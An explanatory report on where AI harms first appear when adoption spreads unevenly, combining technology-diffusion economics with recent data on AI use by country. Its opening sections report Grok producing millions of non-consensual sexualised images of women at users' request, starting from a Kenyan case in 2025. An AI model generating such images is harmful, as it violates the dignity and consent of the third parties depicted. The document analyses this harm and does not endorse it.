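# Where AI harms first surface when adoption spreads unevenly across regions and firms

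## What it means for a harm to surface first

Some countries, firms and people adopt new artificial intelligence (AI) systems years before others, and some adopters use them for much of their work while others hardly use them. AI causes harm both when systems go wrong and when people use them to hurt others. The pattern of harm does not exactly match the pattern of adoption. The people who first experience a harm may live far from those who first record it, and both may live far from those it hurts most.

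One example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that users of the social network X can call on by tagging its account in a reply. In May 2025, Gachie (2025) described how some Kenyans were using it in *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot*. A woman had posted a photograph of herself and asked other users to edit out her sunglasses. One of them asked Grok to remove her top as well, and Grok publicly replied with an altered picture. On the same day, Maiberg (2025) reported the practice to an international readership in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, after a tip from Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Newcombe, relaying Maiberg's story in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, wrote that the practice "seems to have first been popularized in Kenya".

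Eight months later the same thing happened on a different scale. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, used a broader definition that included men and children and put the number at just over three million.

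*Grok'd*, a quick analysis by the investigation group CIR of one hour of requests on 7 January 2026, gives some idea of where the requests were coming from by then. Of the 20 most prolific accounts, five gave a location in the United States (one of them had connected through a Russian version of the app) and two in Canada. Nine more were scattered from Argentina to Indonesia, one of them listed only as "Africa", and four had no location. None gave Kenya. This evidence is thin because it covers a single hour, when it was night on some continents, relies on a keyword search and on locations that users can fake, and concerns the people asking for the pictures, not the women in them. Still, with millions of images and requesters worldwide, Kenya is very unlikely to have had the largest share. By 9 January, Moyo (2026) was writing in *African voices unite against Grok's AI image abuse* that Kenya,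 South Africa and Nigeria had "joined" a global backlash.

So a harm that reporters first tied to Kenya was probably most common somewhere else. The general question is where AI harms first surface when some regions and firms adopt AI long before others, and the practical one is how far early adopters' experience can protect later adopters.

### The basic terms

*Adoption* is when a person, firm or country starts using a technology. A bookkeeper who tries an AI chatbot on an awkward email and keeps using it has adopted it. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population over time, such as from that bookkeeper to most of the offices in the street. The bookkeeper is an *early adopter*, someone who takes up a technology before most others do. *Adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention, or its arrival in a leading place, and its arrival in a given place. If the office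 next door starts using the chatbot two years after the bookkeeper, its adoption lag is two years.

Counting adopters doesn't show how much they use a technology. Suppose all ten architects in one office occasionally ask a chatbot for a synonym, while only two of the ten accountants in another office use it, but for whole tax returns. The architects have greater *breadth of use*, the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. The two accountants have greater *depth of use*, which is how much adopters use it and for how much of their work. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins. Brookings, a research institution in Washington, used these terms in a 2026 briefing to separate how many firms and workers adopt AI from how deeply it changes the way they work.

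*Exposure* is the amount of contact with a technology through which harm could occur. The unit used to measure it can change which group is more exposed. The architects are more exposed than the accountants if we count users, but less exposed if we count tasks where a mistake would cost somebody money.

The *hazard rate* is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure: say, one client who pays too much tax for every thousand returns. It depends on the office as well as on the software. If a senior partner reads every return before it goes out, the chatbot makes just as many mistakes but fewer of them reach a client. That partner is one of the *surrounding safeguards*, the checks, skills, rules and infrastructure around a technology that keep its hazard rate down. (Safety researchers also use "hazard" more loosely. For Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International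 AI Safety Report 2026*, it is anything with the potential to cause harm, whether or not harm follows.)

*Detection probability* is the chance that somebody notices a harmful event, attributes it to the technology and records it. Any of these steps can fail. The client who overpaid may never notice, may blame the accountant, or may learn about the chatbot but not report it.

A *failure* is harm that arises because an AI system does something its user did not want, such as getting a tax return wrong. *Misuse* is harm that arises because a person uses an AI system to injure, deceive or exploit others, as when a caller clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money. In that case the system does what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues define "malfunction" slightly more broadly than failure is defined here, to include departures from what either the developer or the user intended.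 By their definition, the Grok pictures could be both malicious use and malfunction if xAI meant its filters to stop them.

It is hard to establish whether Grok's safeguards had failed. According to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, Grok's account posted that the episode "highlights a gap in our safeguards" after the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme confronted it over another woman's altered photograph. But a chatbot will generate such a sentence when a user presses it, and X had not answered Maiberg's request for comment. The user's intent is a simpler test, and by that test the pictures were misuse.

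A *third party* is someone harmed by another person's use of AI, and may not use AI at all. The grandmother is one, and so is the woman in the sunglasses. Her exposure depended on how many strangers could tag Grok under her photograph, and had little to do with how often she used Grok herself. Third parties also make it unclear where a harm surfaces, because the person who types the request, the person in the picture and the company that runs the system may be in three different countries.

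*External validity* is how far a finding from one group holds for another. An error rate measured in the accountants' office, with its careful senior partner, may be a poor estimate of the rate in a village shop where nobody rereads the work.

### First event, first record, first recognition

"First" can mean the first time the harm happens to anyone, the first time somebody records a case of it, or the first time somebody recognises separate cases as a pattern with a common cause. These three events can be far apart.

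A hypothetical AI tool reads handwritten prescriptions and prints the bottle labels. Rarely, it drops a decimal point, so that 2.5 becomes 25. Pharmacies in Northport buy the tool in January and use it to print thousands of labels a day. In February, a man there takes ten times his dose, is sick overnight, recovers, and assumes the cause was some fish he ate.

In April, a single pharmacy in Eastvale starts using the tool. The pharmacist does not trust it yet, so she rechecks the day's labels every evening. One Friday she finds an incorrect label and calls the customer, who is already dizzy. She then reports the error to the regulator.

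No pharmacy in Midmoor uses the tool, but Midmoor has a poisons helpline that takes calls from the whole country. In September a nurse there realises that six callers since the spring have taken exactly ten times their dose. She asks to see the bottles, finds the same style of label on each, and puts out a warning.

The harm first occurred in Northport, was first recorded in Eastvale, and was first recognized in Midmoor. Anyone who had only the regulator's file would conclude that it began in Eastvale, and might think the pharmacist there was careless, although she was the only person checking. The worst harm could have occurred in a fourth town, where the tool arrived in July and the nearest hospital is four hours away.

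Epidemiologists similarly distinguish the primary case, the person who brings a disease into a group, from the index case, the patient health authorities notice first. Every discovered outbreak has an index case, but the primary case often remains unknown, as it has for the worldwide HIV epidemic. With AI harms, too, anyone can look up the earliest record but can usually only guess at the earliest event.

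The Grok case is harder to date than the pharmacy case. Nobody knows whose photograph Grok altered first. Gachie's article is an early record but not the earliest, because it quotes another site, Android Kenya, which had already described people in India doing the same. Recognition was also gradual. Gachie was calling it a trend in May 2025, and Koltai had seen by then that anyone could do it to any woman who posted a picture. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations only after the surge in altered images that started at the end of December. In Brazil, a lawmaker, Erika Hilton, took the matter to federal prosecutors, according to Fortune (2026). Any date for "first recognition" therefore needs to include who recognized the harm, since a researcher can do so most of a year before a regulator.

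To trace the start of the winter wave, The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the earliest recent request of this kind that Grok had fulfilled. It found one from 17 December 2025 by an account based in Canada. Such a search misses deleted posts and closed accounts, so the wave may have begun earlier and elsewhere. The Canadian request was recorded only because journalists went back to look for it weeks later, when the pattern was already famous.

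### Where to expect it

Harm may surface first where use is heaviest. If every task carries the same small chance of going wrong, whoever runs the most tasks should expect the first accident. The January flood has something of this about it. Grok had been willing to undress women since at least May, and the pictures ran into the millions once a crowd arrived to ask for them. (How much of the jump was extra use is uncertain. Conger and colleagues give the total number of images for the days before Musk's post but not the sexualised share, so people may also have started asking for different things.)

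Harm may also surface first where the surrounding safeguards are weakest. A chatbot's bad advice about a medicine does little damage to someone who will speak to a pharmacist before taking it, but may do a great deal to someone who has no pharmacist to ask. The system itself can also work less well for some people. Bengio and colleagues note that current models underperform in languages less common in their training data. Law is another safeguard. During the Kenyan outcry, The Standard reported, one X user asked whether the country's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act would let a woman sue over such a picture. In Britain, according to CIR, the Online Safety Act explicitly makes it a crime to share AI-generated intimate images without consent. British users still appeared in the January sample despite that law.

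Harm may also surface first where people are watching. Grok posted its pictures in public threads, often directly under the woman's own post, where she, her followers and journalists could see them. "Nudify" apps had been around for years, and Maiberg judged them usually more exploitative than Grok because they produce full nudity, but outsiders can't see a picture made in a private app. In Kenya, people who were already campaigning against the killing of women also spoke out about the Grok images immediately.

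Bengio and colleagues found that embarrassment and fear of further harm make both individuals and institutions reluctant to report AI-enabled fraud or abuse. Official reporting systems are also limited. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

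Where a harm first surfaces depends on exposure, which rises with heavy use, the hazard rate, which rises with weak safeguards, and the probability of detection, which rises with monitoring. A harm comes to light only through all three together, so whichever varies most from place to place tends to decide where it surfaces first, and that factor differs between harms. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) wipes a company's database, the company will know within minutes, and if its safeguards are much like everyone else's, the amount of use decides where this happens first. For wrong advice about a medicine, the differences in safeguards are large and may outweigh those in use. A voice-clone scam can happen to anyone with a telephone, and most victims would rather forget it, so the first known case is likely to come from a place where a bank or police force has begun asking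 about such scams.

A single harm can also surface first in different places, depending on what "first" means. In the pharmacy example, the first event happened in Northport because use was heavy there, a watchful pharmacist made the first record in Eastvale, and the remote town was the worst place to be because it had no hospital.

Use, safeguards and scrutiny are hard to separate as explanations, because a rich city may have the heaviest use, good safeguards and the most journalists at the same time. But each would produce a different pattern. If use matters most, harm should rise and fall with the number of tasks even when reporting stays the same. If safeguards matter more, two places with equal use should suffer different amounts of harm. If scrutiny matters most, reports should jump when a newspaper or regulator starts to look, even if use hasn't changed. These comparisons can't be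 made for Kenya in May 2025, because nobody counted the requests by country. Kenyans may have made more of them, had less to fear from making them, or been quicker to object.

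## Why new technologies reach some regions and firms first

Of these three explanations, economists can say the most about heavy use. They have spent almost seventy years studying why one place gets a technology long before another, starting with research on corn.

### Where the seed companies went first

Hybrid corn, bred by crossing inbred lines, yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn in American fields. Farmers in parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn land under hybrid seed by 1936, but farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, looked for the reasons district by district.

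Almost everywhere the change followed an S-shaped curve. A few farmers tried the seed, then many switched within a few years, then the last ones trickled in. Griliches fitted a logistic curve, the standard formula for that shape, to each area:

share of corn land under hybrid seed = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here t is time in years. K is the *ceiling*, the share at which the curve levels off. The *slope*, b, is how fast the share rises. An area goes from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years with a slope of 1, and in eight years with a slope of 0.5. The *origin*, which depends on a, is the date when the rise begins. Griliches set it at the year hybrid seed reached 10% of an area's corn land.

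When hybrid corn reached a region depended mostly on the seed producers. A hybrid suits a particular growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s. Southern farmers looked slow to adopt because for a decade they had no hybrids worth buying. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) showed that seed producers entered the most profitable markets first, where a lot of corn was grown in a small area and entry cost little. The main invention came from Connecticut, but sales started in the Corn Belt. Denser markets got the seed earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.7 between density and date of entry (1 would be a perfect match), or 0.9 without the Southeast. Entry cost less where a public experiment station had already done some of the breeding, as in Minnesota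 and Wisconsin. Outside Texas, Louisiana and Florida, the southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s.

How quickly hybrid corn spread and how much of the land it eventually covered depended more on the farmers. A yield gain of 15 to 20% adds 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that yields 20, and a large farm gets that gain on more acres. So Iowa farmers switched faster than Alabama farmers even once both could buy the seed. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt. In the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, they had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because on the poorest land the extra corn might not cover the price of the seed.

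Griliches could not fully separate the effects of poor land from those of poor farmers, since the two mostly went together, and sociologists argued with him about how much education and social ties mattered. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) concludes that economic and social causes probably both played a part, but that the economic ones alone explained the differences between states fairly well.

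### Copying the neighbours or waiting for the price to fall

Individual farmers still had to decide when to switch, and they may have copied each other. Edwin Mansfield modeled this kind of imitation in 1961 for firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. In his model, each firm that installs a new machine makes it less risky for the rest. Frank Bass produced the best-known version for consumers in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Someone who has not yet bought the product has a p + qF chance of buying it in the next period, where F is the share of people who already have it, p is the influence of everything except earlier buyers, such as advertising, and q is the strength of imitation.

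In Bass's model, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, 2% of people buy in the first year. Once half have bought, each remaining person has a 22% chance of buying that year, so 11% of the whole population joins. Once 90% have bought, the chance is 38%, but so few people remain that under 4% of the population joins. The total number of buyers therefore follows an S-curve over time. The model predicted the sales peaks of eleven household durables well, and a textbook chapter, *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, shows a close match for video recorders in the 1980s.

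In threshold models, a technology can spread without imitation. Everyone may know about it, but each person has a different amount to gain and adopts once the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a reaping machine costs a farmer £100 a year and saves £1 an acre. It pays only on farms with more than 100 acres of grain. If the cost drops to £50, farms with more than 50 acres adopt it too. When most farms are of middling size, a steadily falling cost also produces an S-curve, because a few very large farms adopt first, then the many middling ones, then the smallest. The economic historian Paul David partly explained why the mechanical reaper arrived late in Britain this way, as Hall recounts. British fields were small, and hedgerows got in the way of the machine.

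The models imply different early adopters. Cabral shows in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* that if a technology spreads purely by word of mouth, its adopters at any point are a representative sample of everyone who will eventually adopt it. In a threshold model, the heaviest users adopt first. The S-curve looks the same either way, so a good fit to Bass's formula is weak evidence of imitation. Average use per adopter is more informative, because it stays level if people copy each other and falls if heavy users adopt before lighter ones.

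That test is harder to apply when a technology becomes more useful with each new user, as fax machines did. Cabral applied it to fax machines in the United States and found that pages per machine rose and then fell, as a threshold model predicts for such a technology. But as the machines got cheaper, fewer people shared each one, which would lower pages per machine even if everybody was faxing more. Most real cases probably involve some of both. To the extent that thresholds matter, early adopters are unusual people, which limits what later adopters can learn from them.

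### How AI companies choose their markets

A chatbot company chooses which languages to support, what to charge and where to launch, even though it doesn't have to adapt its product to Alabama's climate as a seed company would.

The best evidence concerns language. Dafna Bearson and Nataliya Wright studied about 88,000 consumer-facing firms in 171 countries between 2012 and 2023, according to Columbia Business School, where Wright teaches. They used a service that detects the software behind a website and found that only 14% of the firms had installed AI tools, such as customer-service chatbots. Firms headquartered in English-speaking countries were 12% more likely to have done so, which is a small gap in absolute terms, perhaps 15 firms in 100 against 13.

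Bearson and Wright attribute the adoption gap between English-speaking countries and others to which markets sellers target. Most AI start-ups built their websites and products for English speakers. One Israeli founder told them that investors had advised against smaller markets, and an Australian founder valued contracts with big American retailers partly for the data they brought. The gap was no smaller among firms that already used English-language software, so it is unlikely that the tools simply suited customers elsewhere less well. Firms outside the targeted markets also gained at least as much from adopting, though they may have been unusually capable, since they found the tools without being targeted by sellers. However, English-speaking countries differ from others in many ways besides the attention they get from start-ups, and the study can't rule out all of those differences as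 causes.

Pricing can bring a technology to a poorer market first, and law can delay it in a richer one. Hall notes that technology companies often charge little at first to build a customer base, and in August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, first in India. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but did not bring it to the European Union until July, after Ireland's data regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Two launches are weak evidence, but both fit Griliches's account if India is treated as a dense market and European privacy law as a difficult climate.

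### Shorter waits and shallower use

Lags between countries have been much longer than the lag between Iowa and Alabama. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies were adopted after shorter lags.

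In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies, from the spinning spindle to the internet, in 139 countries. They distinguished how late a country adopted a technology from how intensively it then used it. To do this, they compared each country's curve of technology use over time with those of the leading countries. They treated a shift to the right as an adoption lag and a downward shift, after allowing for income, as lower intensity of use, which combines how widely and how heavily a technology is used.

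The average adoption lag was 42 years, and the average intensity of use outside the West was 47% of the Western level. For later inventions, the gap in lags narrowed but the gap in intensity widened. Mean lags fell from 130 years for spindles to 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. They fell by about 1.1% for each later year of invention outside the West, compared with 0.8% within it. Intensity outside the West, relative to the Western level, dropped by 0.5% for each later year of invention, so a technology invented a century after another would have about 40% lower relative intensity there.

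Comin and Mestieri estimated these lags from the curvature of adoption curves, not from records of when each technology first arrived. They dropped about a third of their country-technology pairs because the results were implausible or imprecise. Both trends still held after several changes of method.

Gaps between countries can still narrow as a technology ages. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries converged by about 4% a year within a typical technology. They also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so those that get a new technology early usually got the last one early too.

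### What holds firms back

Adoption also varies widely among firms in the same country and industry. In some American manufacturing industries, the rate of robot adoption is six times as high at the top firms as at the bottom ones, according to London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it*.

Mansfield reviewed several decades of studies in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* and reported that large firms tend to adopt an innovation sooner than small ones, even when it is equally profitable for both. Many of the costs of adoption are fixed, and a large firm can spread them over more output. Firms with younger and better-educated managers also adopted sooner, at least in the industries with data. So did firms that spent heavily on research, which Mansfield thought helped them notice and judge other people's inventions.

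Equipment is often a small part of the cost of adopting a new technology, because firms also have to train people and reorganise work around it. Hall cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that the full cost of a new computer system is about ten times the cost of the hardware. American factories took some 40 years to switch to electric power, partly because they had to redesign their layouts and reallocate tasks. Caselli and Coleman, whose work Hall also reviews, studied members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, from 1970 to 1990 and found that worker skills and complementary equipment were important in determining how fast each country bought computers.

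To adopt AI, a firm also needs its own data. A chatbot can draft a letter for anyone, but it can't answer questions about a shop's stock if the stock records are on paper.

Firms that start late often catch up. Mansfield found that they replace their old methods faster than the pioneers did, and reported the same of countries. The result for countries is hard to reconcile with Comin and Mestieri's finding of a widening gap in how intensively countries use new technologies. The difference may arise because the international studies of Mansfield's time dealt mainly with industrial economies.

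### A small region ahead of a large one

A region with a lower adoption rate can still have more users if its population is larger. Suppose regions A and B follow the same logistic curve, with a slope of 1 and a ceiling of 100%, but B is three years behind and has four times as many people. When A reaches 50%, B is at 1/(1 + e³), or just under 5%. For every 100 people in A there are 400 in B, so A has 50 users and B has 19. Two years later, A has 88 and B has 108.

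| | Adoption in A | Adoption in B | B's share of all users | B's share of all use, if each user there does half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at its midpoint | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 16% |
| Two years later | 88% | 27% | 55% | 38% |
| Five years later | 99% | 88% | 78% | 64% |

After two years, B's adoption rate is still under a third of A's, but most users live in B, where the number of users passes A's after about 20 months. B has most of the first-time users even earlier, from about four months after A's midpoint.

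The last column shows that if people in B use the technology half as much as people in A, B does not account for most of the use until almost three years after A's midpoint. A harm that can affect anyone with an account would therefore move to B well before one that depends on hours of work.

The example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. Comin and colleagues found that the spread of technologies no longer follows a logistic curve when the measure includes depth of use. A real region B would probably have a different slope and ceiling as well as a later start.

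### Whether free chatbots break the pattern

Most of this research concerns things that somebody had to ship, install and pay for, but a free chatbot needs little of that. The Kenyans who asked Grok to undress women in May 2025 needed only a phone and an X account. *Note on the Four Lenses of AI Adoption in Developing Economies* (Bhatia, Antoni and Ciesinski, 2025) describes AI adoption in poorer economies as mobile-first and bottom-up, with entrepreneurs building AI into everyday work and often skipping older infrastructure.

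Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies. They estimated that intensity in developing economies was about 43% of the level in advanced ones for mobile phones and 44% for the internet. For 4G mobile networks they estimated an intensity of 135% and an average lag of only two years, but their 4G data count the people within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

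Free chatbots probably break the pattern of long lags, but there is much less reason to think they break the pattern of shallow use. A clerk in Lagos and a clerk in London can try the same app on the same day, and both would count equally as AI users, because such a count measures only breadth. Getting the app to handle a firm's invoices still takes digital records, skills and somebody with the time to rearrange the work. The company offering a free chatbot can also still decide which languages get the most attention and how much free use to allow. Bearson and Wright studied tools that were also easy to install, and firms still adopted them unevenly, although most of the study period was before free chatbots were common.

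### Adopters who stand to gain

In threshold models, people adopt a technology when they expect to gain enough from it. With hybrid corn, seed producers considered the density of the market and farmers considered their yields. Imitation models add the influence of other adopters, but neither kind of model includes how well an adopter would cope if the technology went wrong. The adopter's own possible losses still have some effect, because anyone unsure of a benefit has a reason to wait. Farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt, for example, held back because the seed might not pay. The models leave out losses to third parties.

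The ability to gain from a new technology and the ability to withstand its failures often go together. A large firm with well-educated managers adopts quickly and is probably better than most at catching errors. But a clinic with one overworked doctor may have the most to gain from an AI system that reads scans, and nobody to check the system's readings.

Adopters also differ in how much they risk on a first try. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of a farm's corn land with hybrid seed the first time. Griliches shows that most began with a small part, and that first-timers planted larger shares only very late in the process. Mansfield likewise found that firms that started late switched over faster than the pioneers. Planting more at first is reasonable when the neighbours have been growing the seed for ten years, provided that one's own fields are like theirs. A late adopter whose fields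 are different risks a larger share of the crop before learning whether the seed suits them.

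## Who uses AI now, by country and by firm

Microsoft estimates that between April and June 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The estimate covers 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3% and Ireland with 49.9% (Al Bayan, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, 2026). The United States has most of the leading AI companies but ranked only 21st, with 33.0% (ifeng, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

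Microsoft also compares the Global North with the Global South. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), the North consists of wealthy industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea, and the South includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The rate was 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South.

All of these figures measure how widely AI is used, not how deeply. Other companies and official statisticians measure different things and don't always agree on which places are ahead.

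### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method. Microsoft starts from the diagnostic data that Windows computers send it, which include visits to 19 AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, because such people may do most of their computing on another device and would pull the rate down. It then scales the result up to the whole working-age population, meaning everyone from 15 to 64:

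AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile factor

The mobile factor depends on how much of a country's web traffic comes from phones. Some people use AI on both a phone and a computer, so Microsoft subtracts an estimate of the overlap, assuming that the two habits are independent. If 10% of people use AI on a computer and 12% on a phone, Microsoft subtracts 1.2 points (10% of 12%) from the 22% total to get 20.8%.

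In parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to send diagnostic data, so Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the global average. Suppose 40% of the users who share data in a country use AI, the global average is 15%, and people there agree to share data half as often as people do worldwide. Microsoft would then use 27.5%, halfway between the two figures. This probably makes AI use in some high-use European countries look closer to the global average than it is.

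The other adjustment, which mostly affects poorer countries, is that Microsoft assigns a regional average where it sees too little traffic. In its mid-2025 list, Nigeria, Ghana, Benin and Mali all have a rate of exactly 8.71%, so that figure is weak evidence about Nigeria in particular. Kenya had enough data for its own estimate, 7.8%, less than a third of the American rate of 26.3% at the time. Kenya is where reporters first noticed people asking Grok to undress women, yet by this measure few Kenyans used AI, although the rate among those with internet access was about 22%.

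Data are also limited for Russia and Iran, and partly for China. Microsoft (2026) reports that these three countries are among the strongest markets for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, along with Cuba and Belarus, and that DeepSeek is spreading quickly in Africa. The list of 19 services leaves out Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance that is very popular in China. The list includes Meta's AI website, but data from Windows computers don't cover people who use Meta's assistant in WhatsApp on a phone.

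Phones are probably the largest source of error, because Microsoft infers AI use on phones from what Windows users do. In a country where only office workers and students own computers, those users may be much more likely to use AI than everyone else, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low if many people there use AI on their phones and never use a computer.

### Counting conversations and website visits

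In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced an index based on its own usage data. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a country with 1% of working-age people and 2% of the use would score 2. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

The two measures differ widely on India. In Microsoft's mid-2025 data, Singapore's rate was about four times India's, but Singapore's Claude index was 17 times India's. Part of the gap may be because Indians prefer other chatbots. Anthropic also counts conversations rather than people, so a high index can reflect many users, heavy use per person, or both. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China and Russia.

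Yan Liu and He Wang of the World Bank took a third approach in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), estimating visits to AI websites from commercial traffic data. They found that middle-income countries accounted for more than half of the visits in March 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%. Misra and colleagues object that ranking countries by traffic per internet user ignores the third of humanity without reliable access. Ranking countries this way also put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can move the average in a tiny country. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* has since used similar data, from the analytics company Similarweb, to compare chatbot use by country and demographic group.

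OpenAI has the largest set of users to study. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues analysed messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts and found that by May 2025 the number of users was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. They left out business accounts, so their results describe use by individuals more than by firms.

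### Most users live in the Global South

Microsoft's averages imply something that its rankings hide. The world rate has to lie between the Northern and Southern rates, and how close it lies to each depends on how many people live there. If n is the North's share of the world's working-age people, then

28.8n + 16.2(1 − n) = 18.8

so n is 2.6 / 12.6, or about 21%. Out of every 1,000 working-age people in the world, about 206 live in the North and 794 in the South. At the two rates, that makes 59 users in the North and 129 in the South. So 68% of users, roughly two thirds, live in the Global South.

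Rounding in the published figures could change the result by only one or two percentage points. The same calculation gives 69% for each of Microsoft's three earlier periods, back to the first half of 2025. Errors in the Southern estimate could change the result more, especially errors for China and India, which together have more than half of the South's users. But most users would live in the North only if the true Southern rate were under 7.5%, less than half the estimate.

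The South also had about two thirds of the users added between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The rate rose more in the North, by 5.9 points compared with 3.1 in the South, but the South has nearly four times as many people.

Which population comes first depends on whether one counts the share of people who use AI or the number of users. The UAE has the highest rate, but it has only about nine million working-age people and therefore fewer than seven million users. In mid-2025, Microsoft's rates implied some 58 million users in the United States and about 140 million in India, even though India's rate, at 14%, was little more than half the American one.

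The split between North and South changes again if we count use instead of users, but nobody has measured how heavily the average person uses AI in each. If users in the South did half as much with it as users in the North, the South would still account for 52% of all use. If they did a third as much, it would account for 42%. The Claude data for India suggest that such differences may be large, but also that a large number of users can outweigh them. Anthropic reports that India, despite its index of 0.27, was second only to the United States in total use of Claude.

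### Is the gap between countries growing?

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes a widening divide in AI use. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
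| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI use has grown by about a quarter in roughly a year in both the Global North and the Global South. Because the North started from a higher level, the same relative growth widens the gap in percentage points. The gap also widens in the early years when two groups follow S-shaped adoption curves that start at different times, so it is too soon to conclude that the South is falling behind for good.

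The Claude data are more discouraging. In its March 2026 report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that the countries that already used Claude most per person had pulled further ahead. The top 20 accounted for 48% of per-capita use, up from 45%. This measure adjusts each country's use for its population, so Singapore counts as much as India, and the 48% is not a share of all conversations.

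Within the United States, by contrast, use became more even across states. The top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. This convergence is slowing, and Anthropic now expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, rather than the two to five it expected earlier. Microsoft has begun to publish figures for individual states and counties in *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

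These results may be compatible. A product that works in one American state works in another because states share a language, a currency, a payment system and most of their laws, while countries share much less. ChatGPT also has a large free service and many casual users, while Claude is most commonly used for coding, and programming jobs are concentrated in certain countries. So casual use may be spreading to poorer countries while professional use concentrates in richer ones. That would resemble the pattern Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies, but with shorter lags and a larger gap in intensity. Two years of data from a few companies aren't enough to establish this.

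### How far income and language explain adoption

Richer countries use more AI. When Misra and colleagues ranked countries by income per person and by AI user share, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Anthropic also found a strong correlation between income and its index.

It is harder to show that income explains adoption. Microsoft's formula multiplies AI use by computer ownership, and richer people own more computers, so the method itself produces some of the correlation. There are also large exceptions. In mid-2025 Jordan, with an income of about $4,500 a head, had an adoption rate of 25.4%, close to the American rate and well above the 16.7% in Japan, where income was more than seven times as high. Most rich countries fell between 25% and 45%, and the United States and Denmark were both below the level their incomes would predict. The Claude index doesn't use computer ownership,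 but income is linked to many other things, including English, programming jobs and attention from sellers, and a correlation can't separate their effects from the effect of income.

Internet access accounts for part of the gap in AI use between North and South. In 2024, 90% of people in the North used the internet, against 66% in the South. If those shares still held in the first quarter of 2026, and everyone who uses AI is online, then 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI that quarter. The North's rate was 1.3 times the South's among internet users, compared with 1.8 times in the whole population. Among people with basic digital skills, it was 1.2 times the South's.

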